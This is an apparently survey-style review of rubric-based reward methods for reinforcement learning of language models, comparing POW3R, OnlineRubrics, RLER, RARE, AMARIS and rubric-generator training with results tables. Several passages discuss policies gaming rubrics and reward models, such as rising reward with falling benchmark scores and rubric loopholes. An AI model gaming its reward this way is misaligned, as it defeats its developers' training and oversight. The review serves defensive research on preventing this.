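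Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of answers to find out why rewards tie. The groups came from a run of their own method, which switches between the two jobs when rewards stop varying. In 24.5% of the groups, all answers received the same reward. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. They conclude that ties come almost entirely from criteria that every answer meets.

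This is good evidence that ties occur mostly at the top of the scale, but only indirect evidence about criteria. The judge, a small 1.7-billion-parameter model, read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall score, so ties might also occur because the judge gives good answers the same high score. High scores were common even in groups without a tie, about 69% of which had every answer at 0.8 or above.

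Tian and colleagues recorded when all eight scripts first got full marks on each criterion in the initial rubrics, and plotted the cumulative share of criteria for which this had happened. The curves rise throughout training in all three versions of their method, and more steeply later on. The steepening matters because, even if the policy never improved, a cumulative curve would rise as training reached more prompts, but it should then flatten on the second pass through the data, when some criteria have already been counted.

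Small groups can make a criterion look saturated too soon. Tian and colleagues took random subsets of their groups of eight scripts. When the full group contained at least one score below full marks, every script in a subset of four still got full marks in 13.2% of cases, compared with 4.7% for subsets of six. Even in groups of eight, a criterion that one answer in ten fails will look saturated 43% of the time.

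### POW3R: weighting criteria by their current usefulness

Many of a rubric's criteria can fail to tell responses apart even before training starts. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts. The prompts came from HealthBench and from their own collection of questions about images, whose criteria people had written and weighted. Between 17% and 26% of criteria were saturated, and no answer met another 20% to 33%.

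About half of the criteria with the highest weights had marks that did not vary, and the weights people had assigned were essentially uncorrelated with how much the marks varied. Within a typical category of criteria, such as accuracy or completeness, 45% to 51% of the weight went to criteria that could not affect the update. Tyagi and colleagues conclude that a criterion's weight both expresses how much it should matter in the final answer and determines how much it influences training now.

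Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weight but multiplies it by a factor that reflects current usefulness. After each pass through the training data, it takes the variance $v_j$ of each criterion's marks and computes

$$g_j = \sqrt{v_j + 0.0001}, \qquad \hat\alpha_j = \operatorname{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ in the criterion's category. The factor starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards $\hat\alpha_j$ after each pass. Every category keeps an equal share of the total reward.

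Suppose a category has two equally weighted criteria, one that all the rollouts meet and one that half of them meet. Their target factors are 0.67 and 1.48. The useful criterion's share of the category's weight rises from 50% to 54% after one pass, and approaches 69% if the pass rates stay the same. Because the factor can't fall below 0.67, a saturated criterion never disappears from the reward.

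Tyagi and colleagues trained six policies with 16 rollouts per prompt and compared four rewards. The table shows the average rubric score on test prompts:

| Policy and test | Untrained | All-or-nothing reward | Fixed weights | Equal weight per category | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
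| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The policies learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, which is given only when a response meets every required criterion, probably because few rollouts received it. POW3R did best in every row, averaging 2.2 points above fixed weights. Nearly half of that gain came from giving each category equal weight, and the changing factors added the other 1.2 points.

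POW3R also raised the share of image prompts on which the answer met every required criterion. For the smaller Qwen model, for example, the share rose from 17.9% with fixed weights to 20.2%. On HealthBench, POW3R improved the equivalent measure over both alternatives for only one of the three policies. It usually scored highest on six outside image benchmarks, but never beat equal category weights by more than 0.8 points. In the comparison by Yazdani and colleagues described earlier, which used different data, POW3R's gain over fixed weights was smaller, at 0.9 points.

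The gains are consistent but modest, probably because of how GRPO normalizes rewards. Tyagi and colleagues report that the new weights widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25% to 37%, but GRPO then divides by that spread. In the example with two criteria, if the rubric had no other category, moving weight from the saturated criterion to the useful one would multiply every difference between rewards by the same factor, and the advantages would not change. POW3R affects the update only by changing the balance among criteria that do vary, so it has no effect on a group in which every criterion is tied.

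Inconsistent judging can also make a criterion look useful. If all 16 rollouts meet a criterion but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be marked as failing. POW3R would then give the criterion more weight than one that the judge marks reliably. This could realistically happen, since the judge used in training disagreed with a stronger reference judge on 8.6% of marks.

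The claim that POW3R learns 2.5 to 4 times faster is harder to accept. It comes from one image policy, with checkpoints 83 steps apart, and compares POW3R with whichever of the two alternatives was slower. POW3R passed a validation score of 46 by step 83, while fixed weights took 249 steps and equal category weights took 332. But POW3R's factors all equal 1 during the first pass through the data, so its reward is identical to the reward under equal category weights until that pass ends. With the published batch settings, 83 steps would cover at most about a third of the 8,000 training tasks. Unless the factors were updated more often than described, the early lead must have another cause, such as chance differences between runs.

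### Why a saturated criterion may still be worth keeping

A criterion that every response meets has no effect on the current update, but it can still penalize later mistakes. Suppose every response says colds are viral, and someone replaces the criterion that checks for this with one that rewards brevity. A later response that omits the cause to save words will then score higher than the rest, because the rubric no longer penalizes the omission. If the old criterion had stayed, with its weight of 5, the response would have lost far more points for the omission than it gained for brevity.

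A criterion with a pass rate of 0.99 still has some effect on training. In a batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, about five groups will contain a failure. If the rollouts in such a group are otherwise equal, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.65, which is a strong correction. This matters most for safety criteria. A penalty for dangerous advice gives no signal while the policy avoids such advice, but deleting the penalty would remove the incentive to keep avoiding it.

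Tian and colleagues provide some evidence on how often policies relapse. They took 940 cases in which they had replaced saturated criteria, sampled eight new scripts for each prompt at two later points, and scored them on the old criteria:

| When the scripts were sampled | Groups in which all eight fully met the old criteria | Individual scripts that did |
|---|---|---|
| At replacement | 100% | 100% |
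| End of the first pass through the data | 56.0% | 86.6% |
| End of training | 66.3% | 90.4% |

Much of the drop from 100% to 56% could be a selection effect rather than forgetting. Tian and colleagues chose these criteria because eight scripts had just met them, and some of those groups of eight probably did so by luck. If each script has a 90% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight meet it only 43% of the time, so a criterion that passes this test once will fail a repeat more often than not. Between the two later checkpoints, the scripts met the old criteria more often, even though meeting them no longer earned any reward.

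Relapse was therefore not a serious problem in this experiment, but the training was short. Tian and colleagues also trained policies with DR Tulu's method, which keeps the initial criteria alongside newer ones, but they left those policies out of this test, so it can't show whether keeping the old criteria would have reduced relapse. Keeping a saturated criterion mainly takes up judge time, since the judge has to mark it for every rollout. The judge could instead mark it on only a sample of prompts, which would take less time and still detect a relapse, and go back to marking it on every prompt if failures reappear.

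## Does renewing criteria from current responses help?

As old criteria saturate, a rubric generator can write new ones from the policy's latest responses. In the methods below, the generator is fixed during training and only its input changes. The methods differ mainly in how they treat existing criteria. OnlineRubrics keeps them all and adds more, DR Tulu's method adds criteria and then prunes the additions, and RARE replaces only the saturated ones. The inventors of all three report gains over a fixed rubric. When other researchers tested such methods, the gains were small or negative.

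### OnlineRubrics: adding the differences between two responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about testing for carbon dioxide to illustrate what a fixed rubric can miss. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, while the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The paper describes the second addition as a strength that the rubric misses. However, sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that remark would reward an error. The example shows that the quality of new criteria depends heavily on the generator's knowledge.

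At each training step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. *Pair* responses from the current policy with responses from a control policy, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. The default is eight pairs.
2. *Compare* the two responses in each pair. The generator, o3-mini, reads them with the existing rubric and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into criteria with positive whole-number weights. It also looks for attempts to game the rubric. Every criterion must rest on something in one of the two responses, and an empty list is allowed.
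3. *Merge* overlapping proposals, which leaves about eight criteria.
4. *Score* the rollouts on the original and new criteria together, and update the policy with GRPO.

In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, instead describes new criteria as accumulating in a pool. The difference matters because even one round of additions can change a rubric substantially. For a chemistry prompt about making a compound from glyoxal, the expert's rubric has 20 criteria, with positive weights totaling 51. The published example adds 13 criteria worth another 43 points, so a valid ring-forming step worth 5 points falls from 10% of the maximum score to 5%. Some of the new criteria also cover subjects already in the expert's rubric, such as hazards, alternative routes and chemical names.

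Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 expert problems in science and mathematics, all with rubrics written by people. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows scores on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics, win rates on two chat benchmarks, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

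| Reward in training | General prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert problems | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria written from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
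| Plus comparison with the initial policy | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Plus comparison with the previous step's policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The headline gain of about 8 points over human rubrics is on AlpacaEval. Longer answers probably account for much of it, since it shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after adjusting for length. The gains of about 2 points on the held-out rubrics are better evidence because those rubrics contain no generated criteria, though the judge was the same as in training.

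Writing criteria from pairs of responses seems to work better than writing them from single responses, especially on the chat benchmarks. But the single responses came from the initial policy, not the current one, so the lower scores could reflect out-of-date responses as much as the lack of a comparison.

Using the previous step's policy as the control worked about as well as using the initial policy. One training step changes a policy very little, so comparing the current policy with the previous step's is nearly the same as comparing two rollouts from the current policy. The benefit therefore seems to come much more from differences among current responses than from tracking how far the policy has moved since training began.

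### What the bound on gradient error covers

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a proposition about missing criteria. Suppose the true reward $U$ is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric's reward $R$ includes only some of them. Let $w_I$ hold the weights of the missing ones, and let $g_U$ and $g_R$ be the policy gradients under the two rewards. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1.$$

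The proof starts from the difference between the rewards, $Y = U - R$, which is the part contributed by missing criteria. Subtracting the mean of $Y$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error to the standard deviation of $Y$ times the square root above. Since every mark is 0 or 1, that standard deviation can't exceed the total missing weight $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$. (It can't exceed half of it, in fact, so the bound could be twice as tight.)

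This is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it need not lower the error itself. Suppose a rubric for the antibiotics question lacks two criteria, one for naming warning signs (weight 5) and one for mentioning resistance (weight 1). Adding the first cuts the missing weight from 6 to 1. But if every rollout already names warning signs, leaving out that criterion caused no error, and adding it doesn't change the gradient.

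The proposition also assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. If the generator adds "exceeds 300 words" with a weight of 3, and the true reward doesn't depend on length, the same argument gives a limit of 9 instead of 6. The calculation also leaves out judge errors and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The proof doesn't depend on where a criterion comes from, so the bound is no more evidence for comparing pairs than for asking an expert.

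*CARE* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric can allow reward hacking. It may have no criterion for a new kind of hacking, or an existing criterion may contain a loophole. OnlineRubrics can add the missing criterion in the first case. In the second, it can only add a criterion to offset the faulty one, which stays in the rubric.

### RLER: keeping the criteria with the largest spread

DR Tulu's method is called Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER). Before training, GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria for each prompt from the results of a web search, and these stay in the rubric permanently. During training, a generator reads each rollout group and adds one to five criteria. After the policy update, the software discards added criteria with zero spread and keeps a fixed number with the largest spread (see the first section). Each new criterion therefore affects the policy at least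 once, however poor it is.

Shao and colleagues compared this loop with training on the initial criteria alone. Renewing the criteria raised the average over three benchmarks of long research answers by up to 2 points. The gap widened over 2,500 training steps, as would be expected if fixed criteria gradually become less useful. The effect is small compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, which was about 11 points over four benchmarks in the final model. The way the initial criteria were written also mattered. After 500 steps with static rubrics, the average score was 56.7 with rubrics based on search results and 55.6 with rubrics written without a search.

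Shao and colleagues tested whether the method needs a stronger model to supervise it by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small open model from which they had built DR Tulu. After 1,000 steps the policy averaged 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models. The four benchmark scores before reinforcement learning average 54.5 (the paper prints 53.9), so training with Qwen3-8B produced about three quarters of the gain achieved with the GPT models.

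That gain came mostly from a benchmark of scientific literature questions that counts citations, where the score rose by 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points. The test also didn't include a run with Qwen3-8B and a fixed rubric. It is therefore good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can supply a useful reward, but it gives little evidence about whether such a model can write useful new criteria.

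The clearest case of renewed criteria catching an unforeseen fault comes from a small experiment on one prompt, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). The only initial criterion was that the response should mention the first paper on the technique. During training, some responses began to include unrelated Python code, a known quirk of Qwen models. The generator detected the code and wrote penalties for it, and fewer responses contained code than in a run with the fixed criterion.

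Few people writing criteria for a literature survey would think to forbid Python code, so this example illustrates well why someone has to read the rollouts. But Shao and colleagues deliberately chose a single, narrow criterion, and a fuller rubric might have discouraged the code indirectly, for instance by requiring relevance. We also can't tell from one prompt how often such faults arise or how often the generator misses them.

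### RARE: replacing only saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues replace a criterion only when all eight rollouts get full marks on it. They can replace up to three criteria at once, and each replacement keeps the old criterion's maximum score. The judge then marks the same eight rollouts on the replacements, and the policy learns from the combined old and new marks. The revised rubric is reused when the prompt comes up again.

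In one case, the criterion required a ghost story to include everything the user had asked for, and all eight scripts did. The replacement required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script revealed that the ghost stood for a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, and its mark fell to zero. Another script, whose ending explained the clues, kept full marks.

Tian and colleagues tested three kinds of replacement. One rewards a quality that some responses show, one rewards the absence of a flaw that some responses show, and the third allows a mixture. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 5,393 requests for video scripts, with GPT-5.4 writing the criteria and Qwen3.7-Plus judging. GPT-5.4 then scored scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures. The results are averages over three types of video and four training runs:

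| Reward in training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.81 |
| RLER, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| MPO, adapted to scripts | 71.61 |
| RARE, revising the rubric for each type of video | 73.89 |
| RARE for each prompt, aimed at desired qualities | 73.96 |
| RARE for each prompt, mixed | 74.63 |
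| RARE for each prompt, aimed at flaws | 75.80 |

The best version of RARE beat its fixed counterpart by 3.82 points and the stronger of the two fixed baselines by 2.99. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the scripts, which could favour RARE, but human readers also preferred RARE's scripts. In 60 blind comparisons with the fixed rubric for each prompt, the majority of readers chose RARE 38 times and the fixed rubric 13 times. On two other writing benchmarks, RARE gained only 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 10, each from a single run.

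Criteria aimed at flaws also stayed informative for longer. They restored differences between rollouts in 78.2% of replacements, compared with 67.5% for criteria aimed at desired qualities. By the second pass through the data, every rollout fully met 24.5% of the flaw criteria, compared with 34.1% of the criteria for desired qualities. When one update produced both kinds for the same rollouts, scores on the flaw criteria had 19% more variance. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a defect leaves the policy free to fix it in any valid way, while describing a strength can push every response towards one solution. These results also fit the earlier finding that generated rubrics capture what makes an answer worse more accurately than what makes it better.

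*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the same idea to an ordinary reward model. A language model periodically reads rollouts with their scores, looks for undesirable behaviour that seems to earn high reward, and writes penalties for it. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score while results on outside benchmarks fell. Adding the penalties improved benchmark results on both tasks.

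RARE's version for shared rubrics gained only 1.08 points, but it allowed a cleaner test of whether revision helps. At the first revision for each type of video, Tian and colleagues split training into two branches from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with the new, and kept the data in the same order. The branch with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. A single revision can evidently improve what the policy learns next.

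### Why the results conflict

In the RARE experiments, RLER scored 1.61 points below a fixed rubric, although it had beaten one in its inventors' experiments. Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), a 2025 method in which a language model periodically analyses scored responses and refines a rubric shared by many prompts, also scored 1.20 points below its fixed counterpart. Tian and colleagues revised MPO's rubric five times during training, as often as RARE's shared rubric.

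Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, ran another outside test. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-8B as judge, and in one condition added criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses, on the model of DR Tulu. Setting their result beside the others shows a pattern:

| Method | Who tested it | Task | Fixed criteria | Renewed criteria | Difference |
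|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Rezaei and colleagues, its inventors | Expert problems | 39.2 | 41.4–41.5 | +2.2 to +2.3 |
| RLER | Shao and colleagues, its inventors | Research reports | – | – | up to +2 |
| RARE, aimed at flaws | Tian and colleagues, its inventors | Video scripts | 71.98 | 75.80 | +3.8 |
| Criteria in the style of RLER | Kim and colleagues | Following instructions | 50.51 | 51.04 | +0.5 |
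| RLER | Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 71.98 | 70.37 | −1.6 |
| MPO | Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 72.81 | 71.61 | −1.2 |

Papers that propose renewing criteria report gains of 2 to 4 points, while papers that use the method as a baseline report changes between −1.6 and +0.5 points. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, and they may also choose tasks that suit it. The table doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the gap, but it does suggest that renewal doesn't always help.

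RLER's generator normally has the advantage of reading the rollouts' search results. The version adapted for video scripts lacked this advantage because it saw only the request, the scripts and the earlier criteria.

The fixed baselines also differ. Shao and colleagues wrote DR Tulu's initial criteria from search results before the policy had answered anything, so renewal introduced the first criteria based on comparing responses. Tian and colleagues wrote their initial criteria by comparing eight scripts from the untrained policy. Because their fixed rubric was already based on comparing responses, RLER had less to add, and RARE's gain is better evidence for renewal as opposed to comparing responses once before training.

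Another explanation, from Tian and colleagues, is that methods that revise a rubric or choose from a pool can discard criteria that are still useful. This could well have hurt MPO, which may rewrite any part of its rubric, but it can hardly explain the result for RLER. Training lasted two passes, so each prompt came up at most twice. The first visit produced at most five new criteria and the pool had room for five, so the limit never removed any before the second visit. Pruning after the second visit came too late to matter. Between visits, the only criteria that could be dropped were those on which every response scored the same, including any that every response failed.

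Selecting criteria by spread without checking whether they favour better responses is a real weakness, as the word count example showed, but by the same arithmetic, the ranking by spread had no chance to take effect in this experiment. RARE doesn't check direction against an outside ranking either, and it did well. Ranking by spread would have far more influence over a long run with many visits to each prompt.

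Dilution of the initial criteria is a more likely cause. The initial rubrics had three to eight criteria, and on a second visit the adapted RLER could add up to five retained criteria and five new ones. If a rubric started with six criteria and all sixteen had the same maximum score, the initial six would account for 37.5% of the reward. RARE keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores constant, so the criteria it doesn't change keep their weight. No experiment has tested this explanation. A test would need a version of RLER that gives the initial criteria a fixed share of the reward.

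Kim and colleagues argue that new criteria have little to distinguish when a prompt is so easy that all the responses are about equally good. Their method therefore changes the prompt as well as the criteria. A language model compares two rollouts, and if it can't tell which is better, it adds one requirement to the prompt, along with criteria for checking it. For example, it might add to the antibiotics question a requirement that a ten-year-old should understand the answer. This method averaged 51.96, compared with 51.04 for renewed criteria and 50.51 for fixed ones. The 0.53-point gain from renewing criteria is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

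Renewal may also help improve the software around a model. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), another paper that tests its own method, uses a rubric to guide changes to an agent's harness, the instructions and tools through which a fixed model works. With a static rubric, performance on held-out tasks fell increasingly behind performance on development tasks. An evolving rubric kept the gap smaller and covered more of the agent's current failures.

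### Adding a memory of earlier updates

A generator that sees only the current rollouts may reverse its own earlier changes to the criteria. It could reward detail at one step, penalise the resulting length at the next, and then reward detail again. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the history of training so that the generator can consult it.

For each rollout, a language model writes a report on possible reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and what the policy should learn next. A second step condenses these reports into a batch summary. Before changing the rubric, the system retrieves recent summaries and searches the archive for similar problems and earlier attempts to fix them. The generator can then correct a fault, raise the standard where criteria have saturated, or leave the rubric alone. It records what it changed and why.

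With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, AMARIS scored 41.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0 on HealthBench. Fixed criteria from *Rubrics as Rewards* scored 37.6 and 31.2 with the same training data, and the best competing methods scored 38.8 and 33.0. Wu and colleagues report that both recent summaries and searches of the archive improved on a version with no memory, and that memory reduced back-and-forth edits. However, AMARIS differs from the fixed-criteria method in much more than memory, because it also uses GPT-5.1 to revise its rubrics and diagnoses the rollouts in detail, a step that can draw on reference answers. The reported error margins come from evaluating a single trained model five times, so they leave out variation between training runs.

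### What renewal costs

With a fixed rubric, a judge that marks all criteria at once needs one call per rollout. Renewal adds the following:

| Method | Additional calls |
|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Eight comparisons and one merging call per prompt at each step, plus the control policy's responses |
| RLER, as adapted to scripts | One generator call per visit to a prompt, with up to ten more criteria in each judge call |
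| RARE for each prompt | One generator call and one judge call per replacement, on about 31% of visits |
| RARE for each type of video | 15 generator calls and 240 judge calls in total |
| AMARIS | One analysis per rollout, plus summaries, searches and a rubric update |

For 16 rollouts, OnlineRubrics raises the number of calls per prompt by 56%, from 16 to 25. The increase depends on the settings. In a smaller configuration, *EvoRubrics* counts 40 judge calls per step for OnlineRubrics and 32 for a fixed rubric, a 25% increase. RARE made 92,176 calls over its three training runs, 7.8% more than the 85,504 for fixed rubrics, because it acts only once a criterion saturates. Its version for shared rubrics added 0.3%.

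RLER, as Shao and colleagues originally ran it, uses more compute than a count of calls suggests. Their judge scores one criterion at a time, so with eight rollouts, five more criteria add 40 judge calls per prompt. AMARIS at least doubles the number of calls if it analyses every rollout, but much of that work happens in the background. Training continues with the current rubric while the next one is prepared, and pauses if the rubric would otherwise fall more than one version behind.

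### Why rewards from different steps can't be compared

Within one GRPO update, changing the rubric causes no difficulty as long as the judge scores the whole group on the same criteria. Over time, the average reward loses its meaning as a measure of progress. Let $\bar R_t(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under the rubric in force at step $t$. The change between two steps has two parts:

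$$\bar R_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - \bar R_t(\pi_t) = \underbrace{\bar R_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - \bar R_{t+1}(\pi_t)}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{\bar R_{t+1}(\pi_t) - \bar R_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{change in the rubric}}$$

A training log records only the total. The two parts can have opposite signs, as they do in data from Tian and colleagues, who scored newly sampled scripts on both the replaced criteria and their replacements:

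| When the scripts were sampled | Mean score on old criteria | Mean score on new criteria |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first pass | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| End of training | 0.957 | 0.931 |

The policy improved under both sets of criteria. But a log that used the old criteria at the first point and the new ones at the second would show a fall from 0.943 to 0.931. The policy gained 0.025 under the new criteria, but changing the criteria lowered the score by 0.037.

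A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest reward could therefore choose the one with the easiest rubric. Stopping when the reward levels off is equally unsafe, because continually replacing saturated criteria can hold the average reward down while the policy improves. The usual warning sign of reward hacking, a rising reward with flat benchmark scores, also becomes harder to interpret. Rewards are harder to compare between runs too, since two runs soon have different rubrics. Shao and colleagues found that their models with the highest training reward did not always do best on benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run. They attributed the mismatch mainly to differences between the criteria and judges used in training and those used in the benchmarks.

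The simplest way to track progress while criteria change is to keep a fixed set that never enters the reward. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out rubrics written by people for this, and Tian and colleagues used their twelve fixed measures. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, propose a stable layer of criteria for comparing checkpoints and a changing layer for training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its rubric only between stages of training, so rewards are comparable within a stage. Scoring one set of responses with both the old and new rubrics at each boundary would measure how much the revision shifts the reward. Tian and colleagues do this when they revise a shared rubric, and they reject any revision that moves the average reward by more than 0.35. Because that is more than a third of the scale, even an accepted revision can shift rewards enough to hide a good deal of progress.

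## Can a model be trained to write criteria that discriminate?

RLER and OnlineRubrics give new responses to a fixed rubric generator. A generator can also be trained on rewards for its own rubrics. It writes several rubrics for the same prompt, each rubric is rewarded for how well it distinguishes between answers, and GRPO makes the rubrics with higher rewards more likely.

A criterion written from a few answers may fit their order only by luck. A generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on thousands of prompts should discourage such criteria. But if the rankings repeat an error across prompts, the generator will learn it.

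### Three ways to reward a rubric

**Agreement with a ranking.** Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-ReAct*, trained a generator to guide search agents. Its rubrics describe what the agent's next action should achieve. At each decision, three Qwen3 models propose 12 actions, and the system picks four distinct ones. Several leading language models each rank the four, and adding up the rank positions gives an "expert" order. Another model scores the actions with the rubric, which produces a second order. The reward depends on Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

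$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. Co-ReAct rescales the result to $(\rho+1)/2$, so that it runs from 0 to 1. With four items, $\rho$ is simply $1 - \sum d_i^2/10$. If the expert order is 1, 2, 3, 4, some possible rewards are:

| Order under the rubric | Sum of squared differences | Correlation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
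| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 12 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20 | −1 | 0 |

Swapping the best two actions lowers the reward as much as swapping the worst two, although errors at the top can do more harm in policy training. The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a rubric that barely separates the actions can receive the maximum. A rubric that orders actions at random has a one in six chance of scoring at least 0.9, because four of the 24 possible orders score that high. And since the "experts" are language models, the reward doesn't penalize a rubric for reproducing a bias they share.

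In use, the agent reads the rubric before acting, a verifier checks the proposed action, and the agent gets one retry if the action fails the check. Kang and colleagues report that this agent outperformed the ordinary agent on two research benchmarks. They also found that rubrics from an untrained generator could mislead the agent and make it perform worse.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric generator without any ranking. The generator writes eight rubrics for a prompt, and a fixed language model writes one response to satisfy each rubric. The same model then scores every response against every rubric. A rubric's main reward is the average score of its own response under all eight rubrics, since a narrow rubric should lead to a response that scores poorly under the others.

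Smaller rewards encourage variation in scores and marks. Each rubric receives 0.1 times the standard deviation of its scores, and each criterion receives 0.1 times the standard deviation of its marks. Neither reward can exceed 0.05, while the main reward can reach 1. A penalty applies to criteria in the same rubric that have identical marks.

These rewards measure only how widely a criterion's marks are spread, so they don't penalise a criterion that favours worse responses. The main reward helps if only one of the eight rubrics favours long responses, but if most of them do, asking for a long response raises a rubric's score. The penalty for identical marks can also backfire, because two essential criteria that every response meets get identical marks even if they test different things.

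The researchers compared how generated and expert rubrics ranked eight models' answers to 700 prompts. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.45 for the 8-billion-parameter GenRubric, 0.43 for GPT-5.2 and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. GenRubric had first learned from about 207,000 existing rubrics, so its lead over Qwen3-8B comes from both stages of training. Its rubrics were also nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which probably reduced ties.

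**Recovering preference labels.** *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains a generator and a judge alternately. The generator writes a rubric from the prompt, and the judge uses it to choose between two answers. The rubric receives a reward of 1 if the choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise.

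The researchers train the judge first, with one stored rubric per example. They show that its gradient is then less noisy than the generator's, because different rubrics give the generator different chances of success. Their proof assumes that the generator's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. The proof makes this order of training plausible but doesn't show that it produces a better final system.

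With Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on tests of picking the better answer. The OpenRubrics generator and judge, which were trained only by imitation, averaged 70.1%. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning in Rubric-ARM helps, though the scores reflect the generator and judge together, not the rubrics alone.

The reward doesn't penalise a rubric when the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the judge can identify the better answer unaided, every rubric gets a reward of 1 and the generator learns nothing from that pair. The generator also picks up any consistent bias in the labels. But because it never sees the answers, it can't write the verdict into the rubric, as happened with some rubrics in C2.

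### EvoLM: newer answers as better answers

A fixed set of labelled pairs becomes less relevant as the policy improves. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds pairs from the policy's own answers. One Qwen3-8B model alternates between training as the policy for 50 steps and as the rubric generator for 50. To train the generator, *EvoLM* pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and labels the newer one as better.

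The generator writes eight rubrics from the prompt alone, and a frozen judge, the small Qwen3-1.7B, scores both answers under each. The generator's reward is

$$0.7\,(s_{\text{newer}} - s_{\text{older}}) + 0.3\,f,$$

where $s$ is an answer's score and $f$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. The paper describes two other ways to build pairs, but mixing all three produced a worse policy than comparing old and new answers alone.

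Training made the criteria more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained generator wrote five general criteria, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly. The trained generator put 80% of the weight on giving the correct area, 144. The share of criteria that state an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Stating the value helps a weak judge, which only has to look for the number. But the generator then has to solve the problem, and if it gets the answer wrong, the rubric will penalise correct responses.

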